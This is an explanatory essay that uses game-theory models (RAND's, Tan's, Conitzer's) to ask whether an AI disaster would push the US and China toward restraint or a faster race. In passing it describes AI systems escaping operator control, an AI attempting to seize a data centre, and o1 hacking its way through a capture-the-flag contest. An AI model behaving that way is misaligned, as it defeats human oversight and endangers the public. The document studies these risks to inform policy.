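# Would a Major AI Accident Make Rival States Cooperate or Race Harder?

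## The question and the ideas it needs

Artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a serious but survivable disaster, such as a nationwide blackout or a wave of cyberattacks that no person ordered. Many people who study AI risk expect such a disaster to push the United States and China toward mutual restraint, because both governments would finally see what they stand to lose. Others expect it to deepen the rivalry. Each government could blame the other, repair the one fault the accident exposed and carry on as before, or decide that it must now build the most powerful systems first.

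The question is mainly about the United States and China because the leading AI developers are American and Chinese. American politicians of both parties describe the relationship as a contest. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a paper on how this talk discourages regulation, quotes a House Republican who told a hearing that "we are in an arms race with China for artificial intelligence". It also quotes Joe Biden's presidential farewell address, in which he insisted that America and not China must lead the development of AI and warned of new threats if the world lacked safeguards. China's government competes too, though it says less about a race. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing using open-source AI to court the rest of the world.

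Both governments also speak of a shared danger. According to the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), worries about catastrophic risks to humanity had put AI at the top of the agenda for Donald Trump and Xi Jinping's meeting in Washington in September 2026. The two leaders then agreed to a dialogue on AI's "risks and benefits" and to a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which match closely except that the American one says "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general. Analysts in ABC News's *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) agreed that the two countries share the risk, but they saw competition looming over the talks.

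### Two games that differ in one respect

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can describe what a disaster would have to change. Suppose that two rival states can each either race toward the most powerful AI or hold back. Their choices can produce four outcomes, and a state's payoff from an outcome is how much it values that outcome. To see the problem, we only need to know how each state ranks the four.

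| A state's ranking | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Best | It races, its rival holds back | Both hold back |
| Second | Both hold back | It races, its rival holds back |
| Third | Both race | Both race |
| Worst | It holds back, its rival races | It holds back, its rival races |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state most wants to race while its rival holds back, because it values the first-mover advantage, which is what it gains by reaching a decisive AI capability before its rival. Racing brings it the best outcome instead of the second best if the rival holds back, and the third best instead of the worst if the rival races. So each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, and the two end up in a mutual race that both like less than mutual restraint. Reassurance doesn't help, because a state would race even if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

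The assurance game swaps the top two places, so a state does best to hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and to race if it expects its rival to race. Mutual restraint is then a stable outcome, meaning that neither side gains by changing course alone. The game is also called the stag hunt, after Jean-Jacques Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post, while any one of them can run off after a hare.

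A mutual race is stable too. A state that stops while its rival keeps going drops from its third-best outcome to its worst, so it doesn't stop. Two governments could both believe that mutual restraint is the best outcome and still race for years because they lack assurance. Assurance is enough confidence that the rival will also hold back to make restraint worthwhile. Such a race could even begin from a mistaken belief that the rival is already racing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. But the paper warns that China may feel compelled to race if the American story that a race is already under way takes hold.

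Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the two states are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They grant advocates of racing their assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. A nuclear-armed rival would then see an American project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before the project was finished. A system able to defeat a great power's military would also threaten its own makers if they lost control of it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would probably hold too much power at home for a democracy to survive. Winning the race therefore looks worse than a mutual halt, which makes racing alone only the second-best outcome.

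The argument depends on how likely a government thinks these dangers are. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and a government confident that it could control its system and deter an attack might still see being the only one racing as its best outcome. A bad accident would directly affect that confidence.

Critics of a pause argue the opposite. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which pointed to a plan by the head of the Chinese company Alibaba for superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. The institute concluded that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It may well be right, but holding back alone ranks last in both columns of the table, so a warning against stopping alone cannot show which game the two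 states are playing. Speeches about beating China cannot show this either, because a state in an assurance game will also race if it expects its rival to race.

Fear could in principle even remove the need for trust. Roussel and colleagues describe a situation they call Safe Harmony, in which each state fears losing control so much that it would hold back even if its rival raced. An accident would have to frighten both governments very badly to create this situation.

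### What counts as a warning shot

AI safety writers call the kind of accident that might do this a "warning shot". *What is a "warning shot"?*, a page on the reference site AISafety.info, traces the term to an essay by the researcher Paul Christiano. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) pictured a world that hands more and more of its work to AI systems, some of which occasionally fail badly. For example, an automated corporation might take the money and run. He thought people would broadly understand the danger but struggle to say how large it was, and precautions would be expensive, so society might not "muster up a response until we have a clear warning shot". He also noted, as later optimists tend not to, that if people get good at stopping small failures early, the medium-sized ones that could serve as warnings may never come.

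In *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, Kokotajlo (2020) defined a warning shot as an event that makes a substantial fraction of governments, AI researchers and other relevant people much more worried. One commenter on the post objected that changing the minds of half the sceptics is a very high bar. COVID-19 would probably not meet that bar as a warning about worse pandemics.

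Defining a warning shot by its effect creates a bigger problem for the question of rival states. If an event counts as a warning shot only when it changes minds, then warning shots change minds by definition, and asking whether they do teaches us nothing. It is better to define a warning shot as an event short of global catastrophe that makes a larger future danger vivid to decision-makers, even if they then do nothing or respond foolishly.

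Even how vivid an event seems depends partly on the observer, and one person may see a warning where another sees a minor bug. The writer Gwern Branwen made this point in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot, code-named Sydney, was behaving alarmingly toward users. A comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes him as saying that a warning shot "is a conclusion, not a fact or observation".

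The term has nonetheless spread. *Preparing for a warning shot* notes that early arguments about AI safety often assumed things would go quickly from "seems fine" to "we lose" with no meaningful warning. AI's uneven development has weakened that assumption. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* on a loss-of-control "warning shot" now offers policymakers five levels of severity to help them judge when to pause and step in.

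The best-known recent prediction comes from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Landymore (2026), in *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*, reports his November 2026 interview with *The Guardian*. "Either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl," Hinton said, referring to the Soviet nuclear reactor that exploded in 1986. He had in mind an AI-powered attack on an energy system that causes "a massive brownout" and knocks out power grids or the financial system for an extended period. He said the world could recover, and world leaders would "sit up and take notice". Asked which leaders, he said those other than Trump. That exception matters because no agreement between the United States and China can happen without the American president.

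Hinton's scenario covers AI systems that act on their own and AI systems that work for people who mean harm. The two cases are very different for rival states. In an accident, an AI system does harm that nobody intended, so both governments can see a shared problem. In a case of misuse, a person or state deliberately uses AI to do harm, and the victims look for a culprit. A near-miss could have been a disaster but was not. AISafety.info's example is an AI system that tries to take over a data centre and fails before it does significant harm. People who reserve "warning shot" for events with mass casualties would not count it as one. A capability demonstration shows what a system can do without harming anyone, as when OpenAI's o1 model hacked its way to victory in a capture-the-flag contest, a computer security competition. Such a demonstration may frighten a government or make the technology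 look worth having.

### The hope, and three ways it can fail

The hopeful argument is that a vivid disaster could push rivals to cooperate. Governments act on the danger they perceive, as Roussel and colleagues stress, and a disaster could raise the perceived danger overnight even if the real danger stayed the same. Rival governments would then share that fear. For example, officials in Beijing who knew that officials in Washington had watched the same AI-caused blackout would have some reason to think that American priorities had shifted along with their own. The disaster would also give both leaders something to discuss and a way to justify the talks at home.

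A vivid disaster may change minds less than this assumes. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* describes a forecasting study in which people sceptical of AI risk considered a series of AI disasters that killed 100,000 people or did more than $10 billion of damage. They predicted that such disasters would raise their estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe only from 0.10% to 0.25%. They were guessing at their own future opinions, and a head of government who had just lived through a blackout might shift much further. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a disaster would automatically cause alarm.

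Even if the alarm is real, people may blame the rival. Attribution, or establishing what caused an accident and who was responsible, is slow, and politicians have to speak within hours. If the power fails along the American east coast and investigators find traces of an AI agent, the agent may have acted alone, or a criminal gang or Chinese intelligence may have directed it. Until investigators know which, many Americans will assume that China was responsible. They will end up more afraid of China than of the technology, and less willing to believe that China would keep a promise to hold back.

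The lesson may also be narrow, so that the response fixes the particular fault and leaves the wider competition as it was. Sometimes a narrow fix is right. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced the probable causes, and the agency went on to land astronauts on the Moon six times. But Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that AI companies cannot diagnose their failures this way and instead retrain a system until the bad behaviour becomes rare. They also expect any survivable disaster to involve a fairly weak AI, because a superintelligent one would leave no survivors to try again. The fix would then target weak AI. If a terrorist used a chatbot to help build a biological weapon, companies could say that the chatbot was too dumb to notice the trick and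 that the solution is a smarter one.

That reply leads to the last failure, in which the race accelerates. If an AI system can black out a country by accident, a state could use one to do the same to an enemy on purpose, so winning the race looks more valuable. A government might then spend more on its own programme and keep it more secret. The disaster also makes racing look more dangerous, so in the terms of the two games it can push a state's ranking in opposite directions. A more sympathetic argument for winning is that the most careful developer should press on in case China gets there first. *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (Kennedy, 2026) reports that Hinton doubts this argument and would rather slow everything down.

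Much of the response to an accident will depend on what people in government wanted beforehand. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that after the attacks of 11 September 2001 the United States toppled the largely unrelated government of Iraq, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. They think a minor AI catastrophe could similarly lead politicians to ban superintelligence, if enough people in governments had prepared for it. Officials who had prepared a crash AI programme could use the accident in the same way.

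### Four questions to ask of every crisis

No AI disaster on the scale Hinton describes has happened yet, so most of the evidence comes from other crises. Asking the same four questions about each crisis makes them comparable.

1. Did the crisis change payoffs? A government may come out of it valuing the outcomes differently, so that racing alone no longer looks better than mutual restraint. Speeches are weak evidence of this. A programme that leaders could have continued and chose to cancel is much stronger.

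2. Did the crisis change beliefs about the rival? A government can want exactly what it wanted before and yet trust the other side more, because the other side opened its records, admitted inspectors or kept a costly promise. It can also trust the other side less.

3. Did the dangerous competition itself slow down? Rivals often cooperate on something next to the competition, such as a hotline or a duty to report accidents, while they go on building the weapons or reactors that frightened them. These arrangements can save lives, but two states with a hotline can still race at full speed.

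4. What would probably have happened without the crisis? Nobody can run history twice, so the best clues are negotiations already under way, drafts already written and trends that had begun earlier. The events of September 2026 show how easily one could go wrong here. American and Chinese officials had held their first AI dialogue, Roytburg reported, before Trump and Xi announced anything, and no great blackout had prompted it. If one had struck that August, it would have been natural to give it the credit.

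## What formal models of the race predict after an accident

An accident can change what a state wants, what it expects of its rival, or both. An example with invented numbers shows how these changes combine. Suppose each state values racing alone at 5, mutual restraint at 4, a mutual race at 2 and restraint alone at 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race and each gets 2 instead of the 4 it would get from mutual restraint.

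Then an AI system that nobody can stop blacks out half a country. Both governments conclude that a more powerful system would be much harder to control than they had thought. The payoff for racing alone drops from 5 to 2, because the winner might not be able to control the system it built, and the payoff for a mutual race drops from 2 to 1.

| The state's choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
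|---|---|---|
| Hold back, before the accident | 4 | 0 |
| Race, before the accident | 5 | 2 |
| Hold back, after the accident | 4 | 0 |
| Race, after the accident | 2 | 1 |
| Hold back, after an accident that brings blame | 4 | −3 |
| Race, after an accident that brings blame | 2 | 1 |

Before the accident, racing was the better choice however likely the rival was to hold back. The accident has produced an assurance game, so the state's choice now depends on the probability, q, that it thinks the rival will hold back. Holding back brings 4 with probability q and nothing otherwise, so it is worth 4q on average. Racing brings 2 with probability q and 1 otherwise, which averages 1 + q. Holding back is better when 4q is greater than 1 + q, which means when q is above 1/3.

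Now suppose that each government also suspects the other of causing the blackout. Being at the mercy of such a rival looks much worse, so the value of restraint alone falls from 0 to −3. Holding back is now worth 4q − 3(1 − q), which exceeds 1 + q only when q is above 2/3. Both governments fear the technology as much as they did without blame, but each needs twice as much trust in the other to hold back, and their suspicions have probably reduced that trust. A government that saw a 50% chance of its rival holding back would hold back if there were no blame, but race if there were.

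An accident could also frighten everyone without changing what states do. If it lowered the payoff from racing alone only from 5 to 4.5, a state would still do better by racing against a restrained rival than by holding back too, so no reassurance would help. If it instead pushed the payoff from a mutual race below zero, the state would hold back even against a racing rival, which is the Safe Harmony that Roussel and colleagues describe.

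### A model from RAND

Published models are attempts to derive such payoffs from things a government could at least estimate. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) is one such attempt, written for RAND, an American research organisation. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can replace human thinking in most or all tasks that matter to the economy or the military.

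In their model, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first. It receives A, and the other receives B, the value of adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both pay c, a cost that stands for the risk of misuse, loss of control or war between great powers. The expected payoffs for one country are then:

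| The country's choice | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Accelerate | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival keeps to the baseline, accelerating improves a country's odds of being first. That improvement is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but it costs c. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

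and an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game, if c is the larger. Say that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.25. The improvement in the odds is then worth 20. If both governments put c at 10, accelerating alone brings 70 and mutual restraint 60, so they race. If an accident convinces them that c is really 40, accelerating alone brings only 40, and mutual restraint still brings 60.

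However, if the rival accelerates, c appears in both of the country's payoffs, so it doesn't affect the choice. Accelerating is better by 20 whether c is 10 or 10,000. In this model, a country will not hold back against a rival that it expects to accelerate, no matter how frightened it is. Fear instead lowers the amount of trust the country needs in order to hold back. Holding back pays when q is greater than (0.5 − x)(A − B)/c. In the example, this threshold is 80 per cent if c is 25, 50 per cent if c is 40 and 25 per cent if c is 80.

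Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the risks alike, a limitation they acknowledge. This assumption is doubtful after an accident. A blackout in the United States could raise Washington's estimate of c to 40 and leave Beijing's at 10, since Chinese officials might blame American carelessness. China would then accelerate regardless of what the United States did, and the United States, knowing this, would accelerate too.

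They also mention, as a possible extension, that faster development could cause minor accidents and a public backlash that stalls progress. This would weaken the incentive to race even if nobody became more afraid of catastrophe. If the backlash raised the slower country's chance of being first from 25 to 40 per cent, the better odds from accelerating would be worth only 8, less than the original c of 10, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game.

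### When the choice comes round again

Governments can change their pace over time, so Abraham and colleagues also model a race with many rounds. In each round AGI arrives with some fixed probability, and until it does, both countries earn ordinary returns from the AI they already have. The researchers consider an agreement in which both countries keep to the baseline until one cheats, after which both accelerate permanently.

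Such an agreement can hold even when a single choice would be a prisoner's dilemma. In the earlier example of that dilemma, a country had 20 to gain from accelerating alone and c was 10. If ordinary returns are the same at either pace, a country that cheats gains an advantage for only one round before the other responds. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in that round, the advantage is worth 2 on average. But cheating also brings on the full c of 10, because both countries will accelerate from then on. Cheating is worthwhile only if the chance of AGI in a single round is above one half.

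This makes the effect of an accident harder to predict. Greater fear of catastrophe raises c and strengthens the agreement. But a blackout caused by a surprisingly capable system may convince governments that AGI is close, which makes a single round of cheating more tempting. If hurried products sell well, accelerating is also profitable in every round until AGI arrives, so an accident that scared customers away from those products would encourage restraint.

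The agreement also depends on detecting cheating. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI each year, if a country could hide its programme for seven years, AGI would more likely than not arrive before anyone responded, and in this example the agreement would fail. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress that restraint requires ways to verify what the other side is doing, and an accident does not create these by itself.

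Another RAND researcher, Philip Root, is less hopeful about repeated play. His *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but both sides end up sabotaging each other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated play and the option of a preemptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes risks that build up over time, such as misuse, loss of control or the spread of the technology to others.

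Cumulative risk can change a game in which recklessness is rewarded in every round. In the laboratory game of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who always cut corners earn more than two careful ones unless their accumulated risk of losing everything exceeds about 13 per cent. An accident could make people notice a risk that had been growing. The cooperation Root has in mind supports nonproliferation, but two rivals could agree to keep AGI away from everyone else while still racing each other.

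### How much fear is enough

Whether a plausible accident could turn the race from a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game depends on how frightened governments need to be. Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety arguments, wrote in 2026 that deterrence could not stop the race unless the probability of doom was "well north of 50%". *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post by a philosophy teacher who writes as Ikaxas, disputes this with simple arithmetic.

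Suppose a government values winning the race with a system under control at 1, losing it to the rival at −1, nobody building superintelligence at 0, and doom, meaning that the winner loses control, at −k. If the rival holds back, building alone is worthwhile only if the probability of doom is below 1/(1 + k). This threshold is 50 per cent for a government that thinks doom is as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent if it thinks doom is 9 times as bad, and 1 per cent if 99 times as bad. Above its threshold, a government prefers mutual restraint to building alone.

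One commenter objected that winning might be at least as good as doom is bad, because the winner could shape the whole future, but conceded that real decision-makers do not calculate this way. The effect of an accident depends heavily on how bad a government thinks doom is relative to winning. In the forecasting study, sceptics expected a deadly AI disaster to raise their risk estimate only from 0.10 to 0.25 per cent. A government that took these figures as its chance of losing control would need to think doom at least about 1,000 times as bad as winning is good to prefer mutual restraint before the disaster, and about 400 times as bad afterwards. The disaster would therefore change the preference only of governments that put the ratio between about 400 and 1,000.

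Ikaxas also points out that a greater fear of losing the race never turns the assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, since a state whose rival holds back is in no danger of losing. But fear of losing does raise how much a state must trust its rival before it holds back itself. With a 20 per cent probability of doom and k at 9, it would need to think its rival had a 44 per cent chance of holding back. If it thought losing three times as bad as winning is good, it would need 62 per cent. So Ash's worry does little to show that mutual restraint is irrational, but it is a decent argument that restraint would be hard to reach, especially when an accident has just made the rival look more dangerous.

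Grace (2026) makes a related point in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, arguing that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish actor. But governments may care mainly about being ahead. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own capability minus a multiple of its rival's. Safety work slows capability, so each state does less of it than would be best for both. This measure of security leaves out loss of control, so no accident, however bad, could change how much safety work a state chooses to do. The paper justifies the omission on the grounds that domination by a rival is an immediate danger and loss of control a prospective one. A large enough accident would make that distinction hard to maintain.

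The blog post *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) explains why shared evidence of failures might matter more for AI than for other problems. Countries that overfish visibly deplete the fishery, so the gains from overfishing shrink until restraint looks better. AI capability does not run out in this way, and much of what goes wrong inside a laboratory stays hidden from its rivals. The post therefore predicts that AGI will remain a prisoner's dilemma until both sides stop believing that they can race and win. It lists shared evidence of AI systems failing in ways their operators did not intend as one thing that could end that belief. If one government concealed an accident, its rivals would not have that evidence.

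### Whether a second racer adds to the danger

In the RAND model, one accelerating country causes the whole cost c, and a second adds nothing to it. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, by the game theorist Vincent Conitzer (2026), shows how much the results depend on this assumption. It considers two players who can each start a process in which AI systems design better AI systems. Starting it gives a player a benefit of 1 and does expected damage r to both players.

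If the risks from two such processes add up, starting one has a net value of 1 − r whatever the other player does. At r = 3/4 this is a prisoner's dilemma, because each player gains 1/4 by starting but ends up with −1/2 when both start. At r = 3/2, starting one is a net loss, so each player holds back without needing to trust the other. An accident that doubled the perceived damage from 3/4 to 3/2 would end this race on its own.

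But perhaps such processes either always end in disaster or never do, and nobody knows which. Running two is then no more dangerous than running one. At r = 3/2, both players get 0 if neither starts a process and −1/2 if both do, while a player who holds back alone gets −3/2. This is an assurance game, which Conitzer compares to two neighbours sharing a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if they lived there alone. But if one is lighting them anyway, the other might as well enjoy some too, since a flammable house will burn down either way.

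Conitzer finds it odd that anyone would end up in this position, because the natural thing is to light no candles. His best explanation is that both neighbours got used to lighting small candles, so when only large ones are on sale, each still expects the other to light them. If a similar habit keeps an AI race going, an accident that both governments watched could break it, because each would know that the other had been warned too.

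A state's response depends on what its officials think the accident showed. If they decide that every project can go wrong in its own way, each extra project adds danger, and stopping is worthwhile even if the rival continues. If they decide that nobody can control this kind of AI, that conclusion is more alarming but gives the state less reason to stop alone, because doing so would achieve little.

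The model by Roussel and colleagues falls between these extremes. In it, the winner's level of safety decides whether disaster happens, so a state that pauses while its rival races still reduces the danger a little, because it might win and would then be safe. The model assumes a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins. In a winner-takes-all race between two evenly matched states, with little uncertainty about the technology, each state prefers a mutual pause once it thinks that losing control would be about 1.6 times as bad as winning safely is good. It would pause even against a racing rival once that ratio reaches about 8.9. Doubling the uncertainty about the technology lowers these thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2.

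An accident could therefore help by making superintelligence look less certain to work, as well as more dangerous. But it may not persuade both sides equally. If one state has an 80 per cent chance of winning when both choose the same policy, it prefers a mutual pause for almost any level of harm from losing control. The state behind prefers one only when that harm is more than 3.1 times the value of winning. If an accident convinced both that the harm was twice the value of winning, the leader would want a mutual pause, but the state behind would race anyway, and so the leader would race too. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay based on the paper, judges that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing outweigh the drawbacks.

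### Why a worse disaster might change nothing

The economist David Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that warning shots alone will not slow the race, a much bleaker conclusion than the RAND researchers reach.

His two players are near the end of a race to AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy first or let the other do so. Deploying costs I. With probability π the system is safe and produces a prize worth V, of which the follower gets a share S and the leader gets the rest. With probability 1 − π it fails and both players suffer D, the cost of ruin. Their expected payoffs are:

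Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A player wants to deploy first when leading is better than following. The ruin term, (1 − π)D, is in both payoffs, so it drops out of the comparison. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. What remains is a threshold for the value of the prize, above which each player rushes to deploy:

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Neither player would choose to deploy at this point if it had no rival to worry about. Deploying is worthwhile in itself only when the leader's payoff is above zero, which requires a prize worth at least

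V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Let I be 10, S be 0 and π be 0.5. Then V_P is 20 whatever the cost of ruin. V_S is 120 if D is 100 and 220 if D is 200. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because a player in it deploys although it expects to lose by doing so. The width of the region is V_S minus V_P, which grows from 100 to 200 in the example. (Tan subtracts in the opposite order, which reverses the sign, but he too concludes that the region widens as D grows.)

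If the prize is worth 50 and D is 100, a player expects to lose 35 by deploying first and 50 by letting its rival deploy first. If an accident persuades both players that D is 200, those expected losses rise to 85 and 100. Deploying first is still better by 15, so the accident does not delay deployment.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a nuclear first strike can expect to survive as long as its enemy fears retaliation, so the horror of nuclear war is a reason not to strike. Refraining from deploying AGI doesn't protect a state in this way, because a rival's failed system would ruin it too. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes the argument for policy readers by saying that nobody would normally build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, but they might if the prize were the world.

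In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find the same kind of behaviour among companies. Above a critical market size, firms in their model race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off.

### Why the two models disagree

Tan's cancellation is already present in the RAND model, where c makes no difference to a country whose rival accelerates. But Abraham and colleagues' RAND model also allows for a rival that holds back. In Tan's model somebody always deploys, so the only alternative to going first is going second. Tan explains that the RAND countries choose before the race begins, whereas his are already in it and take the rival's acceleration as the default.

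Adding a little hope to Tan's model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a state gives its rival a probability q of holding back if it holds back too, in which case nothing happens and the payoff is 0. With S at 0, the threshold for deploying first becomes

(I + q(1 − π)D) / π

If q is 0, the threshold is Tan's V_P of 20. If q is 0.1, it is 30 when D is 100 and 40 when D is 200. If q is 0.5, it is 70 and 120 for the same values of D. So how bad ruin would be matters as soon as the state sees any real chance that its rival would also stop, and a frightening accident can have more effect when there is more trust.

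We cannot tell from the models whether the United States and China are at the stage RAND describes or the one Tan describes. Tan's assumption is more convincing near the end of a race, when a rival may be weeks from finishing and a promise to stop is hard to check. He thinks reliable monitoring would calm the earlier stages, because a state that knew its rival was years behind could take its time over safety. Near the end, monitoring could backfire, because a laggard that saw its rival about to finish might deploy an unsafe system in self-defence. An accident therefore has a better chance of producing restraint if it happens while both sides are still far from a decisive system.

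### What an accident does to Tan's own formula

Tan's conclusion about warning shots also depends on what people learn from them. He treats a warning shot as raising D, the size of the disaster. But he also writes that events such as a trading agent triggering a global financial crash or a grid-balancing system cutting power to hospitals would confirm that the probability of ruin is not zero. In his model that probability is 1 − π, which is separate from D. A government that watched an AI system escape its operators' control would probably become less confident that it could deploy a stronger one safely, which means a lower π.

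Unlike D, π does not cancel. If an accident cut π from 0.5 to 0.25, V_P would double from 20 to 40, and a state that would have rushed to deploy for a prize worth 30 would now wait. Tan also assumes that π rises with time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly. Suppose a state believed that two years of research had given it a 50% chance of a safe system, and the accident convinced it that the chance was only 25%. At the slower rate of progress this implies, it would need almost five years of research in total to reach 50%.

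So Tan's formula predicts that some warning shots would slow the race, but the effect could be small. If governments think the prize is worth thousands, it makes no difference whether the threshold is 20 or 40. If the value of the prize is rising, a higher threshold only delays deployment. If that value doubles every year, doubling the threshold adds one year. The accident could also make AI look more powerful and so raise V, the value of the prize. Even a state that waited longer might still deploy far too early, because halving π raises the break-even threshold V_S from 120 to 340 when D is 100.

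All this assumes that each government loses confidence in its own systems as well as its rival's. If it doubts only the rival's, D becomes part of the comparison again and speeds up the race, an effect Tan calls the saviour premium.

### Remedies that an accident might bring about

Tan allows that a warning shot could work indirectly if it were severe enough to make governments adopt measures that change the payoffs. One such measure is private liability. A regulator would require the developer to put up collateral before deployment, and would keep it if the developer deployed without an independent safety certificate, whether or not disaster followed. Only the leader can lose this money, so it does not cancel out. In the example, collateral of 20 would raise V_P from 20 to 40.

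A planner who counted both players' losses would want a much higher threshold, 220 when D is 100. Reaching it would take collateral of 2D, or 200. Tan accepts that nobody could post collateral worth twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but he expects smaller sums to help, particularly against disasters the world would survive. Rival states face a more basic difficulty because no regulator has authority over both Washington and Beijing. Each could impose liability on its own companies but would hesitate to slow them down unless the other did the same.

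Tan's other remedy is to share the prize, through an agreement such as a windfall clause that would distribute the gains from AGI after someone had built it. Guaranteeing the follower a quarter of the prize would also raise V_P from 20 to 40. A share of about 45 per cent would raise V_P to the planner's 220, and an equal split would remove the reason to go first. Tan prefers to combine the two remedies, because a state might choose to forfeit its collateral if the prize were total dominance.

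Tan assumes, however, that the first state to control AGI would dominate the other in every domain, so the loser could not make the winner share the prize. An accident might persuade both governments to sign a windfall clause, but each would still have to believe that the other would honour it after winning.

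## The argument that a disaster makes it more urgent for a responsible actor to win

After an accident, some people will conclude that their own side must now build the most powerful AI as fast as it can. They can reach this conclusion out of concern for safety, in four steps:

1. The accident shows that the technology is dangerous.
2. Somebody will build it anyway.
3. We are more careful than they are.
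4. So we must get there first.

People who accept this argument may be the ones who fear an AI catastrophe most. That fear may not lead to restraint, because a worse accident strengthens the argument's first premise, that AI is dangerous, without weakening the others.

### Who makes the argument

Tan calls this reasoning "benevolent preemption" and attributes it to the heads of three American AI companies. In his account, Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted to be at the frontier to "maximize leverage" over the industry's safety standards. Elon Musk launched xAI to counter competitors' systems that he considered misaligned. Sam Altman of OpenAI presented democratic AI under American leadership as the only hedge against an authoritarian version.

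Altman's worry is different from Musk's. A rival might build an AI that escapes its control, or build one that works as intended and use it to dominate everyone else. An AI accident is good evidence of the first danger and much weaker evidence of the second, but people who want to win often cite both dangers.

Amodei's own essays are more cautious than Tan's summary. He writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that refusing to build AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast is reckless. He has tried to make safety something that companies compete on. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says this "Race to the Top" means setting an example, not building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He argues that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, other companies take an interest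 in that practice. But he also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he admits that being ahead speeds up the field.

According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that the United States should get far enough ahead to "cash in" part of its lead, spending the time on extra safety work when AI began to improve itself. He thought its lead would also let it oversee an international safety regime. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes a cruder version of the argument from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which called Chinese dominance of AI "the single greatest risk".

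Public Chinese versions of this argument are much harder to find. *Triple Risk* quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". China's government usually presents itself as a responsible partner in writing global rules, which is the third step of the argument without the fourth.

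But an official in Beijing could look at the United States and sincerely decide that China was the responsible party that needed to win. Trump has proclaimed that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in early 2025 his administration sought to dismiss the majority of federal employees working on AI, including AI safety. Katzke and Futerman also quote Amodei's hope that military superiority through AI could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

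### How the saviour premium works

In Tan's basic model, the cost of ruin cancels out of the decision to deploy first. It stops cancelling when a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. Let π_self be the probability that the player gives to its own system being safe, and π_rival the probability it gives to its rival's. V is the prize, D the cost of ruin and I the cost of deploying. If the winner takes the whole prize, the player expects:

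Leading: π_self V − (1 − π_self)D − I

Following: −(1 − π_rival)D

Subtracting the second from the first gives what the player gains by going first:

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

The last term is the saviour premium. It is the expected loss from ruin that the player thinks it avoids by deploying in its rival's place, and it grows with D. The player will want to go first once the prize is worth more than:

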